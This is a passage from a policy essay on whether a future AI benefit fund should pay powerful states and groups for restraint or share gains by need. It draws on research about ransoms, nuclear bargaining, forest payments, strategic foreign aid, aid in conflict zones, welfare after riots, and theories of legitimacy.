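The result is fairly encouraging for anyone who wants to share AI's gains early, because it suggests that a leader should settle reasonable claims before anyone attacks and that the danger comes mostly from those still left out. But the evidence is less clear-cut than the summary suggests. Governments choose when to concede, so the cases before and after fighting may differ in other ways, and the estimated gap between them is uncertain for autonomy. Bormann and Savun also count only new wars, so their main results would not show it if a peaceful concession led many other groups to make demands or quietly buy weapons. A state that expanded its AI programme after watching a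 rival get paid would be responding in a similar way.

### Evidence from ransoms

The evidence that payment encourages more threats is stronger for kidnapping for ransom, which is plain extortion. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) divided countries into three groups by how often they made concessions, then used a statistical model of kidnapping counts to detect changes in the rate. Between 2001 and 2013, successful negotiations by terrorists led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. Between 1978 and 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%.

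At the higher rates, a country that would otherwise have had 100 kidnappings would have had 164 to 187. These estimates come from past events because nobody can randomly assign countries to pay ransoms, and countries that pay may differ in other ways from those that refuse. Refusing does not end the threat either, since terrorists kept kidnapping Americans and Britons for publicity even though their governments refused to make concessions.

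The closest parallel to kidnappers in AI is a small group that uses cheap cyberweapons against data centres. Like them, it could attack repeatedly, choose among many targets and use one payment to prepare the next attack. Others could easily copy it. This strengthens the case for spending on defence instead of paying.

Evidence from ransoms applies much less to great powers. A great power spends hundreds of billions of dollars on AI because it expects the technology to bring wealth and military strength. A payment might affect how far it goes, but would seldom be the reason it started. A middle-sized state that could rent chips and announce a worrying project for a few hundred million dollars falls between a ransom-taker and a great power, and it may be the case to worry about most.

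### States that bargained with nuclear technology

Several states have bargained using *nuclear latency*, the ability to build a bomb quickly without yet having one. In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), the political scientist Tristan Volpe compares Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran to examine when this ability won concessions from a superpower.

He finds that more capability does not always bring more bargaining power. A state far from building a bomb cannot make a convincing threat, while one that is very close can threaten easily but will struggle to convince anyone that it would stop. The best position is in between, around the point where a state is gaining the ability to produce the material for a bomb.

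If AI works the same way, payments would encourage states to build up to the middle of the range and wait there. The useful middle may be narrower for AI, because a state that promises to stop can keep a hidden copy of a model on a few disks, whereas inspectors can watch it dismantle a uranium enrichment plant. Promises to stop would then lose their value earlier, except where the threat depends on large data centres that inspectors can see.

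Volpe's cases show that nuclear latency can be useful in bargaining. He selected states that had used it that way, so we cannot infer from his cases how many states acquired it for that purpose. Most countries that built reactors presumably wanted the electricity.

#### The 1994 deal with North Korea

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon and stopped building two larger reactors. The United States promised to arrange two modern reactors, which are less suitable for making weapons, by a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would get 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. The United States also promised to give formal assurances that it would not threaten or attack North Korea with nuclear weapons.

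The deal combined several of the four kinds of payment. The reactors and oil replaced electricity that North Korea was giving up, and the promise about nuclear weapons was an assurance. But North Korea had already agreed not to build a bomb when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. To the extent that the benefits were given in return for restraint it already owed, they were closer to extortion. North Korea could reply that the treaty allows members to withdraw, so the test again depends heavily on a view of states' rights.

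Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years, and North Korea never completed the two larger reactors, which could have produced plutonium for many bombs. The modern reactors fell far behind schedule. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a different route to a bomb, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted Yongbyon and tested its first bomb in 2006. The next year it agreed to shut Yongbyon down again in exchange for energy aid worth up to a million tons of fuel oil, but it later restarted the site.

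Opinions differ on whether the first deal was a mistake. It delayed the plutonium programme for most of a decade, and the alternative Washington considered in 1994, an air strike, could have started a war. But North Korea sold the closure of the same site twice. A leader in AI that pays a rival to switch off its data centres faces the same risk, since the rival can switch them on again when it wants another payment. Paying in instalments, and paying much more for dismantling equipment than for pausing it, would make this less profitable. The secret enrichment work also has a likely parallel in AI, where a state might close the data centres that inspectors know about and continue elsewhere.

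It is harder to say whether the deal taught other countries to seek a bomb. Iran's nuclear programme, for instance, began long before 1994. Treisman argues that appeasing a hypothetical nuclear-armed North Korea would not show that the United States lacked the resolve to fight states without nuclear weapons. That may be true, but a state without nuclear weapons could take the appeasement as a reason to get them.

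### Forest payments and the choice of baseline

A payment can reward the wrong behaviour even when nobody makes a threat. Under REDD+, a framework from the United Nations climate talks, developing countries can receive money for reducing emissions from forest loss. Measuring a reduction requires a baseline, the amount of clearing expected without the scheme. The simplest baseline is the recent average.

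If countries are paid $100,000 for each square kilometre of forest they save, a country that cuts its clearing from 1,000 square kilometres a year to 800 gets $20 million a year. A country with an equally large forest that keeps clearing 20 square kilometres a year gets nothing, although it still clears far less.

A country that expects such a scheme can also gain by clearing more forest beforehand. If the first country had cleared an extra 300 square kilometres a year while officials were measuring its average, later reducing clearing to 800 would earn it $50 million a year instead of $20 million. Few governments would clear forest only for this reason, since farming and logging usually matter more, but the baseline gives them less reason to stop early.

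Brazil's Amazon Fund, which Norway began financing in 2008, first measured progress against the average amount of forest cleared between 1996 and 2005, which was 19,500 square kilometres a year. The fund's rules required a new average every five years so that Brazil could not keep collecting money for beating an old, very high figure. But under this rule, a country that succeeds earns less for each later year of success.

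Guyana had the opposite problem, because it had cleared very little forest. When Norway agreed in 2009 to pay it up to $250 million, the two governments set the baseline halfway between Guyana's own deforestation rate and the much higher average for developing countries. Guyana could therefore earn money for keeping its forest, but also while clearing slightly more than before, so part of the payment was for a reduction that did not happen.

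An AI agreement that paid states to reduce their computing power below last year's level would have the same flaw as a simple forest baseline. It would favour the states that had built the most, encourage others to buy chips before measurement began, and pay nothing to a country that had never built a large data centre. Using figures from before the negotiations would remove the reason to stockpile. A blended baseline like Guyana's would pay something to countries that had held back, though the money might go to states that had no plans to build anything.

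REDD+ is a better guide to these accounting problems than to the behaviour of hostile states. Clearing forest is usually an ordinary economic activity, so the payments are closer to compensation than to extortion. Officials can measure forest loss from satellites, and a country cannot quickly regrow an old forest to sell it again. Computing power is easier to hide, easier to move and much quicker to replace than forest, so officials running an AI scheme would probably find it harder to tell real restraint from a programme built to be paid for closing it.

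## What aid and welfare programmes show about strategic and need-based giving

No international fund yet distributes the gains from AI. But governments have spent decades giving money to other states and to their own poor, sometimes to relieve need and sometimes to get something in return. Their record offers some evidence on what happens to the poor when governments choose recipients for strategic reasons, and on whether giving to the poor brings peace.

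### Who gets foreign aid

Alesina and Dollar (2000), in *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?*, compared the aid that countries received with their incomes, policies, colonial histories and votes at the United Nations. They found that politics and strategy, including which European power had once ruled a country, shaped aid as much as the recipients' needs and policies did. In an earlier version, they had written that politics mattered "much more".

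In giving aid, France favoured its former colonies, Japan favoured countries that voted with it at the UN, and the United States gave Egypt and Israel far more than their poverty could explain. These are correlations, so they don't show whether Japan's aid won votes or countries that already agreed with Japan happened to get more aid.

A temporary seat on the UN Security Council allows a cleaner test of strategic giving, because it gives a country more influence for two years without making it poorer. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the aid each developing country received while on the Council with the aid it received in other years between 1946 and 2001. American aid rose by 59% on average, or about $16 million a year for a typical member.

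The increase in aid depended on how much the Council mattered at the time, which Kuziemko and Werker measured by counting *New York Times* articles about it. Members' aid did not rise in years with little coverage, but it rose by nearly 170% in the third of years with the most. It returned to roughly its old level soon after their terms ended, so the increase probably didn't happen because donors had noticed how poor the members were.

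The pattern is more certain than the amounts. The 59% figure just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and when Kuziemko and Werker left out years in which a country received no American aid, the increase in busy years fell to about 40%. They also could not observe how members would have voted without the money. The extra aid shows that donors pay for influence, but not quite that they pay to avoid harm. A Council member can withhold a useful vote but can't do damage, so the aid is closer to a reward for cooperation than to extortion.

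*Aid effectiveness and donor motives* (Dreher, Lang and Reinsberg, 2024) reviews the large literature that followed and concludes that donors do take a country's poverty into account, but that it plays "a minor role". In the largest of the estimates it selects, a country with 1% less income per person gets about 0.55% more aid, so a country half as rich as another would get about 46% more. A Council seat increased American aid by more than that, although the two figures come from different donors and methods.

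Between 1960 and 2013, the poorest fifth of countries received only about 2% to 5% of all aid in any year. This is a rough measure of neglect, because many poor people live in countries outside that fifth. But aid also tends to miss the poor within countries. One study in the review covered 1,400 World Bank and African Development Bank projects in 17 African countries and found that more aid went to regions with more rich people.

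Practical difficulties, as well as strategy, can steer aid away from the places that need it most. In a survey experiment, World Bank project leaders said that aid worked better in poorer or more remote areas, but they tended to avoid those areas because projects were harder to run there. A fund set up to give only according to need could make the same mistake if it judged its staff by how smoothly their projects went.

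Aid allocation has improved somewhat since the Cold War, with a growing share going to poor countries. Dreher and colleagues also report that international organisations focus more on poverty than individual donor governments do. But channelling aid through them does not fully remove political influence. Kuziemko and Werker found that aid from UNICEF, whose directors had all been American, rose by 63% for countries that sat on the UN Security Council in important years.

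### Whether strategic aid still helps the poor

Aid that a donor gives in return for a vote can still help the recipient. In *Geopolitics, Aid, and Growth*, Axel Dreher, Vera Eichenauer and Kai Gehring (2018) tested whether it does as much good as other aid. They found that aid committed while the recipient sat on the UN Security Council had a significantly weaker effect on economic growth than aid committed at other times. The result also held for Africa alone, where countries mostly take turns on the Council, so membership is less related to how well a country is doing.

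One plausible explanation is that a donor who wants a vote has less reason to turn down a bad project, and can't easily complain afterwards if the money disappears. But growth has many causes, so its link with aid is hard to measure, and growth does not always reach the poor. The finding is also about how much each dollar achieves, so it does not show that strategic aid does harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that strategic aid does half as much good per dollar as ordinary aid. A Council member that gets an extra $16 million then gains as much as it would from $8 million of ordinary aid. If the donor found new money, the member's poor are better off and nobody else is worse off. If the donor took the $16 million from an equally poor country without a seat, the poor as a whole lose the equivalent of $8 million of ordinary aid. The studies of Council members do not show which usually happens.

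Other evidence is mixed. *The Costs of Favoritism* (Dreher, Klasen, Vreeland and Werker, 2013) used the World Bank's own evaluations and found that projects in politically favoured countries were no worse on average, but were worse where the country was already in financial trouble. *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2010) found that over the four years after a country's election to the Council, its economy shrank by 3.5% relative to those of countries that were not elected, and it became less democratic. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith suspect that rulers use the extra aid to secure their own position. However, a seat brings other changes besides aid, so aid may not explain the whole loss.

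Strategic aid looks more successful if we judge it by what donors wanted. Dreher and colleagues find good evidence that aid can buy political concessions, while its effect on growth is small at best. Kuziemko and Werker interpret the same facts more hopefully. They conclude that aid's poor record against poverty doesn't show that aid designed to reduce poverty would fail, because donors gave much of that money for another purpose.

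### Village projects and cash in the Philippines

A government would seldom have to choose between stability and fairness if giving to the poor reliably brought peace. Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston tested whether it does by studying two programmes in the Philippines, where communist and Muslim separatist rebels have fought the government for decades. They found that the programmes had opposite effects on the conflict, and reported the results in *Aid Under Fire* (2014) and *Conditional Cash Transfers, Civil Conflict and Insurgent Influence* (2016).

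| | Village projects (2014) | Cash transfers (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| What people got | Small public works, such as roads and water systems, that villagers chose at meetings | Monthly payments to poor families who sent their children to school and to health checks |
| Comparison | Municipalities just poor enough to qualify, against others just above the cut-off | 65 villages that a lottery put in the programme, against 65 that it left out |
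| Effect on conflict | A large increase in casualties | A substantial fall in violent incidents, and less rebel influence |
| Main limit | The result applies to municipalities near the cut-off | There were few villages, and the comparison ended when the others joined |

Most of the extra casualties came from attacks that rebels started while villages were still preparing their projects. Crost and colleagues think the rebels were trying to stop the programme because its success would have reduced their support. Planning a road takes months of public meetings and official visits, so the rebels knew where to strike and had time to do it.

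Cash gave the rebels much less to attack. The payments were worth roughly $11 to $32 a month and went straight to families, without a building site or a series of meetings. A rebel commander who wanted to stop them would have had to rob or intimidate hundreds of households, and would have risked losing their support.

In both programmes the money went to villagers, but the rebels decided whether to fight. A programme that makes villagers content may leave the rebels weaker next year, which gives them a reason to attack now. Aid to the poor can therefore provoke violence even when the poor want peace. This is a small-scale example of the preventive war that Fearon describes.

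The two studies do not prove that the form of the aid made the difference, because the programmes also ran in different years and places. Later evidence suggests that cash isn't always safe. In *Cash and Conflict*, Patrick Premand and Dominic Rohner (2024) studied a large government programme in Niger that also chose its recipients at random. The transfers did not reduce conflict, and if anything briefly increased it. Many of the attacks were carried out by foreign groups such as Boko Haram, which had little need of the villagers' goodwill.

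India's rural jobs programme, which guarantees each rural household 100 days of paid work a year, had a more encouraging result. Thiemo Fetzer's *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?* (2020) compares districts before and after the programme reached them. Before the programme, a failed monsoon tended to lead to more violence in areas with Maoist rebels, but this link largely disappeared once people could count on the work. The programme seems to have helped by giving families an income when joining the rebels would otherwise have been most tempting.

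Wider reviews do not support a simple rule about how aid affects violence. In *What Do We (Not) Know About Development Aid and Violence?*, Christoph Zürcher (2017) examined 19 studies and concluded that aid in conflict zones was more likely to increase violence than to reduce it, unless the government already had reasonable control of the area. Dreher and colleagues call the evidence mixed, though they think aid can reduce conflict somewhat.

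One of the best-known warnings about food aid, that it fuels civil conflict, now has weaker support. Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian (2014), in *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict*, used changes in American wheat harvests to estimate the effect of food aid, since the United States gives more away after a large harvest. They found that the aid increased civil conflict. Paul Christian and Christopher Barrett (2024), in *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation*, showed that long-term trends in wheat production and conflict could produce this result even if food aid had no effect.

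### Paying men who were both poor and dangerous

Aid is more likely to secure peace if it goes to the people who would do the fighting. In *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?*, Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan (2016) studied a programme for just over 1,000 men in Liberia, most of them former fighters. Many were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. The programme offered some of them, chosen by lottery, counselling, training in farming, and tools and supplies to get started.

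About fourteen months after the programme ended, the men who had taken part earned more from farming and spent about a fifth less time on illegal work than men whom the lottery had left out, though they hadn't given it up altogether. War had meanwhile broken out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire, and commanders were recruiting in Liberia. Men from the programme were also less involved with these recruiters.

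Because of a problem with a supplier, some of the men did not get all of their farming supplies and expected a cash payment later instead. These men cut back most on illegal work and contact with recruiters. A man who left for a war could take money he already had, but he risked losing a payment he was still waiting for. This supports the earlier suggestion to pay a rival in instalments, although a farmer waiting for a modest grant is in a very different position from a government deciding whether to build superintelligence.

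The trial has other limits. The men reported their own behaviour, and may have played down their crimes to the people who had helped them. Few Liberians went to fight, so the trial measured interest in fighting better than participation in it. The lottery also did not decide which men would be left waiting for cash.

Another Liberian trial found that money may not be enough. In *Reducing Crime and Violence*, Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan (2017) studied 999 men in Monrovia who were involved in crime. Lotteries determined whether each man received $200, eight weeks of group therapy, both or neither. Cash alone had little lasting effect. Therapy followed by cash reduced crime and violence substantially, and a follow-up ten years later still found a reduction of about half.

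Both programmes served stability and need, because the men were very poor as well as dangerous. But a government choosing recipients by need alone would have had no reason to prefer a former fighter to an equally poor neighbour who had never fought. A government could avoid this unfairness by opening the programme to every poor young man in the district, though this would cost much more. The farming programme did not encourage people to fight in order to qualify, because most of its recruits were veterans of a war that had ended years earlier.

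### Relief after riots

Governments may also pay their own poor to restore calm. *Regulating the Poor* (1971), an influential history of American welfare by Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, argues that governments expand relief when mass unemployment or other upheaval leads to disorder, then cut it once order returns so that people have to take low-paid work again. On this account, need has little effect on policy until the needy become a threat.

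Their main modern example was Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), which paid mostly single mothers. The number of families receiving it rose by 17% in the 1950s, then by 107% between the end of 1960 and early 1969. Most of the second increase came after 1964, as riots spread through American cities. Poverty was falling at the time, so growing need can't easily explain the rise.

The timing alone proves little, since the whole country was changing in the 1960s. In *The Conditional Effect of Violence as a Political Tactic*, Richard Fording (1997) compared states with more and less Black unrest over time, controlling for other differences. Welfare did expand more after unrest, but the size of the response depended on the electoral position of Black citizens, which suggests that riots and votes worked together. In *The Political Response to Black Insurgency* (2001), Fording also looked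 at imprisonment and found evidence that states responded to unrest by increasing both welfare and imprisonment, apparently using both to keep order.

In *Social Amelioration through Mass Insurgency?*, Robert Albritton (1979) disputed Piven and Cloward's whole thesis, arguing that changes in federal law explained the growth in welfare better than riots did. Supreme Court rulings also contributed. In 1968 the Court stopped states from refusing aid to children because their mother had a relationship with a man, and in 1969 it struck down rules that made newcomers wait a year for benefits. Piven and Cloward could reply that unrest helped bring about these changes, which may be partly true. But if every reform of the period counts as a response to disorder, it is hard to see what evidence could count against their thesis.

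Some welfare also expanded without any threat of revolt from the people it helped. In 1965, for example, the United States created Medicare, which pays for older people's health care. Older people had votes and public sympathy, which can protect people who cannot cause disruption.

Later events give mixed support to the second half of the thesis, that relief shrinks when calm returns. The riots had largely ended by the early 1970s, but the number of families on AFDC kept rising, with some interruptions, until 1994. The payments lost roughly half their purchasing power between 1970 and the mid-1990s because states did not raise them in line with prices. In 1996 Congress replaced the programme with one that limited how long most families could receive federal money. A family that joined the rolls during the unrest might therefore have stayed on them for years while the value of its payments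 slowly fell. Inflation might also erode an AI dividend that workers won while they could still strike, without any government voting to cut it.

Disorder can also turn other voters against the people who need help. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) studies the riots that followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968. Rain kept people at home in some places, so the level of violence varied partly by chance, and Wasow could compare areas that had more with areas that had less. He estimates that the violence moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in that year's presidential election, probably enough to decide it. Richard Nixon won after promising law and order, yet the welfare rolls kept growing during his first term.

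## Whether concessions to the powerful undermine legitimacy

A government that makes concessions in response to disorder can lose the support of people who took no part in it. An AI fund that paid states for their ability to do damage would run a similar risk on a larger scale. It would also raise the moral question of whether people who get less because they threaten nobody have any reason to respect the fund's decisions.

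### The right to rule and the belief in it

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two meanings of legitimacy. An institution has *normative legitimacy* if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and attaching rewards or penalties to them. It has *perceived legitimacy* if people widely believe it has this right. A fund might be popular only because nobody knows its directors are stealing from it, and an honest fund might be hated because of a false rumour.

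On their account, an institution can be legitimate without being just. People disagree too much about justice, and if everyone withheld support from imperfect institutions, there would be none left to improve. They propose three less demanding standards. The imaginary $100 billion fund, which paid $60 billion to claimants with leverage, would struggle to meet at least two of them.

*Minimal moral acceptability* means that an institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as the rights to physical security and subsistence. Paying a rival does not in itself violate anyone's rights, although paying a ruler who spends the money on secret police might. The fund also does not automatically violate the rights of hungry people it fails to feed. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that an institution has a duty just because it has the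 money and nobody else is acting.

*Comparative benefit* means that the institution provides something people could not otherwise get. The institution's legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do much better. If the leader could pay its rival from its own defence budget and leave the whole $100 billion to the poor, a single fund that made the rival and the poor compete for money would be hard to defend.

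The last standard, *institutional integrity*, requires an institution's conduct to match its declared goals. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending conditions in the 1990s for countries with powerful patrons. A fund that presented itself as relief for the world's poor but sent 60% of its money elsewhere would have the same mismatch. It could avoid this by describing itself as a fund for peace and development.

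An institution can fail to meet one of these standards and still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough and it is able and willing to improve. This exception could matter a great deal for AI, where the alternative to an unfair agreement might be a catastrophic race.

Buchanan and Keohane also want institutions to allow outside scrutiny by publishing reasons for their more controversial decisions and letting critics challenge their goals as well as their performance. Having officials answer to somebody is not enough. The World Bank has long been accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. An AI fund that reported faithfully to Washington and Beijing would have the same problem.

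### A truce and a principled settlement

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls distinguished two ways an agreement can last. One is a *modus vivendi*, which resembles a treaty between hostile states, each of which keeps it only because breaking it would currently do it too much harm. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe were in this position. Both thought that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so they tolerated each other only while neither could win.

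In what Rawls called an *overlapping consensus*, people with different beliefs support the same principles, each for their own moral reasons. They would keep supporting those principles even if their side became dominant.

Suppose the rival in the earlier example receives $35 billion a year and then falls so far behind that it would settle for $10 billion. A leader that sees the agreement as a truce will cut the payment to $10 billion, while one that believes it owes $20 billion for research the rival gave up will keep paying at least that much. Moral reasons would therefore ease the commitment problem if both sides sincerely shared them. Buchanan and Keohane similarly argue that institutions can keep their supporters when circumstances change if that support does not rest only on self-interest or fear.

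Truces can last, however. Nuclear deterrence helped keep the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting each other directly for four decades, although they shared few political principles. Rawls was also writing about citizens of a constitutional democracy, who have much more in common than the American and Chinese governments do. Those governments might agree on a narrower principle, such as that nobody may risk everyone's survival.

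People who live under a truce can also come to value it for itself. Rawls thought that religious toleration began as a modus vivendi and developed in this way. An AI agreement might do the same, but this seems less likely if officials recalculate the payments every year according to who could do the most damage, since every government would then have a reason to maintain its ability to do damage.

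### Whether the worst off have reason to accept

There is a simple argument that schemes which pay for threats cannot be legitimate:

1. The terms of a scheme must be justifiable to everyone it binds.
2. Only the harm they avert can justify payments that track threats.
3. The worst off bear the cost of these payments.
4. The worst off therefore have no reason to accept the scheme.

The conclusion does not follow from the argument as stated, because the worst off may also want to avoid the harm. But each premise is partly right, and the argument can be repaired.

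If the United States paid China to stop a project, the agreement would bind only those two countries. A farmer in Malawi could call it unjust, but it would have no authority over her. Forethought's draft treaty, however, would penalise any country that trained a large model without permission. Malawi would have to obey that rule, so its people can reasonably ask for a justification.

Justifying an arrangement is different from getting people to agree to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Rawls's social contract is hypothetical, based on what free and equal people could endorse. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement cannot bind anyone. Rawls's defenders answer that the agreement is only meant to help us work out what we already owe each other.

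Actual consent is also a flawed test of legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that weak states join bodies like the World Trade Organization voluntarily, given what they would lose by staying out. In The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026), Emrys Schoemaker argues that countries with little capacity face similar pressure to join one of the blocs competing to govern AI. If a poor state must choose between $67 per poor citizen and nothing, its signature shows only that it prefers $67 to nothing. Requiring every government's consent would also let any tyranny block the scheme. It therefore seems best to ask whether people could reasonably accept the terms, and to treat signatures as weak evidence that they could.

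The second premise is too broad, because some payments to dangerous states are compensation or assurance. It is plausible for the other payments, including any share a state receives only because it is better placed to threaten others. Averting harm is a real reason to make these other payments, but only while the threat lasts and only if defence would not be cheaper.

Who bears the cost of stability payments depends on what the leader would otherwise have done with the money. In the original example, the $60 billion in payments would have gone to the poor, and the break-even risk of collapse was 57%. If the leader would instead have kept $40 billion of that money, dividing by need alone would give each poor person about $94 rather than $156, and the break-even risk would fall to about 29%. If the leader would have kept all $60 billion, the payments would take nothing from the poor, who would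 gain from any reduction in the risk of collapse.

A leader has an interest in claiming that it would have kept the money, so the claim is more believable if separate budgets for aid and security support it.

The worst off sometimes have a reason to accept a payment to the powerful, but that does not give the recipient a right to it. A family may have every reason to pay a kidnapper even though he does not deserve the money. The fund is more like a relative who manages the family's savings and pays the ransom from them. A villager could accept the fund's authority to make the payment and still condemn the government that demanded it.

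This defence becomes much weaker if the recipient also helps to run the fund. A relative secretly working with the kidnapper could not claim the family's trust. States that are paid because of their threats should therefore have no vote on how large those payments are.

Another defence is that a scheme without the powerful would achieve nothing. This can justify paying them enough to join, but no more. If the rival would join for $35 billion but bargains its way to $45 billion, the need for its participation does not justify the extra $10 billion.

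### Stating the reason openly

One way to test a payment is to ask whether the giver could state the reason for it to everyone affected. Immanuel Kant proposed a similar test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), arguing that a policy affecting other people's rights is wrong if it would fail once they knew the principle behind it.

Who states the reason also matters. In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1992), the philosopher G. A. Cohen imagines a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that this child will not be with hers unless they pay, and that they should therefore pay. The kidnapper cannot give this argument without embarrassment, as a friend of the family could, because he himself makes its second step true. Cohen used the example to criticise talented people who say that the poor should accept lower taxes on high incomes because the talented will otherwise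 work less.

The table applies both tests to the fund, supposing that someone has to explain each payment to a villager who gets $67.

| Payment | Reason | Could the recipient give this reason to her? |
|---|---|---|
| To a rival that closed a lawful AI programme | It gave up something valuable for everyone's safety | Yes, if the payment matches the loss |
| To a state that fears domination | It would otherwise be at the leader's mercy | Yes, though she might ask why the leader isn't paying |
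| To a state that would attack a harmless data centre | An attack would cost more than the payment | No, because it could simply not attack |
| To displaced workers | They lost their livelihoods | Yes, but she might ask why they need $1,500 each |
| To displaced workers who could riot | A riot would cost more than the payment | Only if they have some other claim |

Passing Kant's test doesn't make a payment right. Kant noted that someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide his principles. A dominant AI state could announce that it meant to keep all the gains from AI, but that would not make it fair.

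Buchanan and Keohane accept that openness can also make negotiations more likely to break down, because delegates who bargain in public may posture aggressively. They therefore support a strong presumption of transparency that allows exceptions. For an AI agreement, governments could bargain in private, then publish every payment and the reason for it before their legislatures voted. This rule would prevent some concessions, perhaps including Kennedy's secret promise about the missiles in Turkey. But it would be hard to tell a villager that Kennedy should have let the Cuban crisis continue for the sake of openness.

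### Three bargains from history

#### The Security Council veto

When governments met in San Francisco in 1945 to found the United Nations, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China insisted on permanent Security Council seats and a veto over its main decisions. Smaller countries objected, but an Australian proposal to limit the veto won only 10 votes, with 20 against and 15 abstentions. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told the others that if they defeated the veto they would have torn up the Charter, and then tore up a copy in front of them.

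Connally's argument has the same flaw as the kidnapper's, since his own government was helping to make its premise true. There was a better reason for the veto, which anyone could have given. If the Council ordered military action against a great power, it might start another world war, in which smaller countries would suffer too. Buchanan and Keohane add that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states that dominate an institution than from powerful states acting outside it.

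How long the privilege has lasted is harder to defend. Changing the Charter requires the agreement of all five permanent members, so Britain and France still have vetoes, while India, with about a fifth of the people outside China, has none. No African country has a permanent seat. The concession made to the powerful in 1945 reflects neither power nor need today. The Council now treats stopping mass violations of human rights as one of its main aims, and Buchanan and Keohane also think its legitimacy suffers if its voting rules prevent it from doing so.

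In 2022, after Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, the UN General Assembly decided to hold a debate within ten working days of every veto. The rule gives other states a regular occasion to ask for reasons, though it takes no power from the five permanent members.

#### The nuclear treaty and India

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The same five hold vetoes on the UN Security Council. Every other country that joins must forgo nuclear weapons. In return, it gets access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

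The cut-off was a double standard from the start, but other countries had their own reasons to accept it. Most did not want the bomb themselves and wanted assurance that their neighbours would not build one. Nearly every country has joined the treaty. But their patience has limits, and in 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether. None of the nuclear powers has signed it.

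India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear device in 1974, and several exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control nuclear sales. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from its usual requirement that buyers open all their nuclear sites to inspectors. India kept its nuclear weapons and agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection.

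India got its exemption from nuclear trade rules without threatening anyone. Washington wanted a strong partner in Asia, but supporters could also publicly give reasons that other countries could accept: India had a good export record, needed electricity and would allow more inspections than before. Still, South Africa, which had dismantled six bombs and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, could reasonably ask why India received similar access to technology without giving up anything comparable. No member left the treaty over the exemption. But if an AI agreement made similar exceptions for non-members, members would have less reason to keep commitments that non-members had not made.

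#### Payments to slave owners

In 1833 the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire and gave the owners £20 million, about 40% of what the government spent in a year. The roughly 800,000 enslaved people received nothing. Most field workers also had to keep working for their former owners, largely without pay, until 1838 under a system called apprenticeship.

The slave owners' leverage was mainly political, since they and their allies had seats in Parliament and could delay the abolition bill. The government first offered them a £15 million loan, but they negotiated a £20 million grant. Enslaved people had leverage through revolt. Up to 60,000 of them rose in Jamaica in 1831–32, and the colonial authorities executed more than 300. The revolt helped convince politicians that slavery could not go on, but it won the rebels no share of the money.

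Supporters openly justified the payment on the grounds that the law had treated enslaved people as property. This shows why openness is not enough, since the people whom the law had called property could not be expected to accept that reason. An enslaved woman might still have preferred a payment to the owners over ten more years of slavery, so the payment may have been defensible as a way to end slavery quickly.

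That defence covers only the money paid to the owners. It does not explain why the enslaved got nothing, when they had a far better claim because their labour had been stolen for years. A government's need to buy off the powerful can explain why it pays them, but it does not cancel what the government owes everyone else.

### What people accept in surveys and experiments

People often refuse a bad offer even when refusing costs them money, but they do so less often when the other side could not have offered more. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher had one person divide 10 points with another, who could accept the division or leave both with nothing. When the first person offered 2 but could have offered 5, 44% of recipients refused. When the only alternative was to offer nothing, 9% refused the same 2 points.

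If people judge international schemes the same way, the poor may accept a small share from a leader that has no better choice but resent the same share from one that could easily give more. But experiments with student volunteers playing for small sums are weak evidence about world politics, and a hungry person may not feel able to refuse any offer.

Climate treaties offer evidence on a larger scale. Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, asked people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to choose between imaginary agreements whose features varied at random. Jordan (2013), in *A new approach to making climate treaties work*, puts the sample at about 8,500 people. Improving the design turned majority rejection into majority support in three of the countries and raised support from 29% to 47% in the United States.

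An earlier version of the study, Bechtel and Scheve's *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (2012), gives more detail.

| Change to the agreement | Effect on support, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 80 countries take part instead of 20 | +9 |
| 160 countries take part instead of 20 | +15 |
| Countries pay in proportion to current emissions, instead of only rich countries paying | +5 to +7 |
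| Household costs rise from 0.5% to 1% of national income | −10 |

(Jordan gives a larger effect, of about 15 points, for going from 20 to 80 countries.)

An agreement in which rich countries paid more than poor ones, but poor ones paid something, was about as popular as one in which countries paid according to their emissions. The people surveyed apparently wanted every country to contribute, not only rich ones. Bechtel and Scheve also asked them how much of a possible gift-card prize they would give to another winner, depending on how much that person gave. Those who matched the other person's generosity most closely cared almost twice as much as the rest about how many countries took part.

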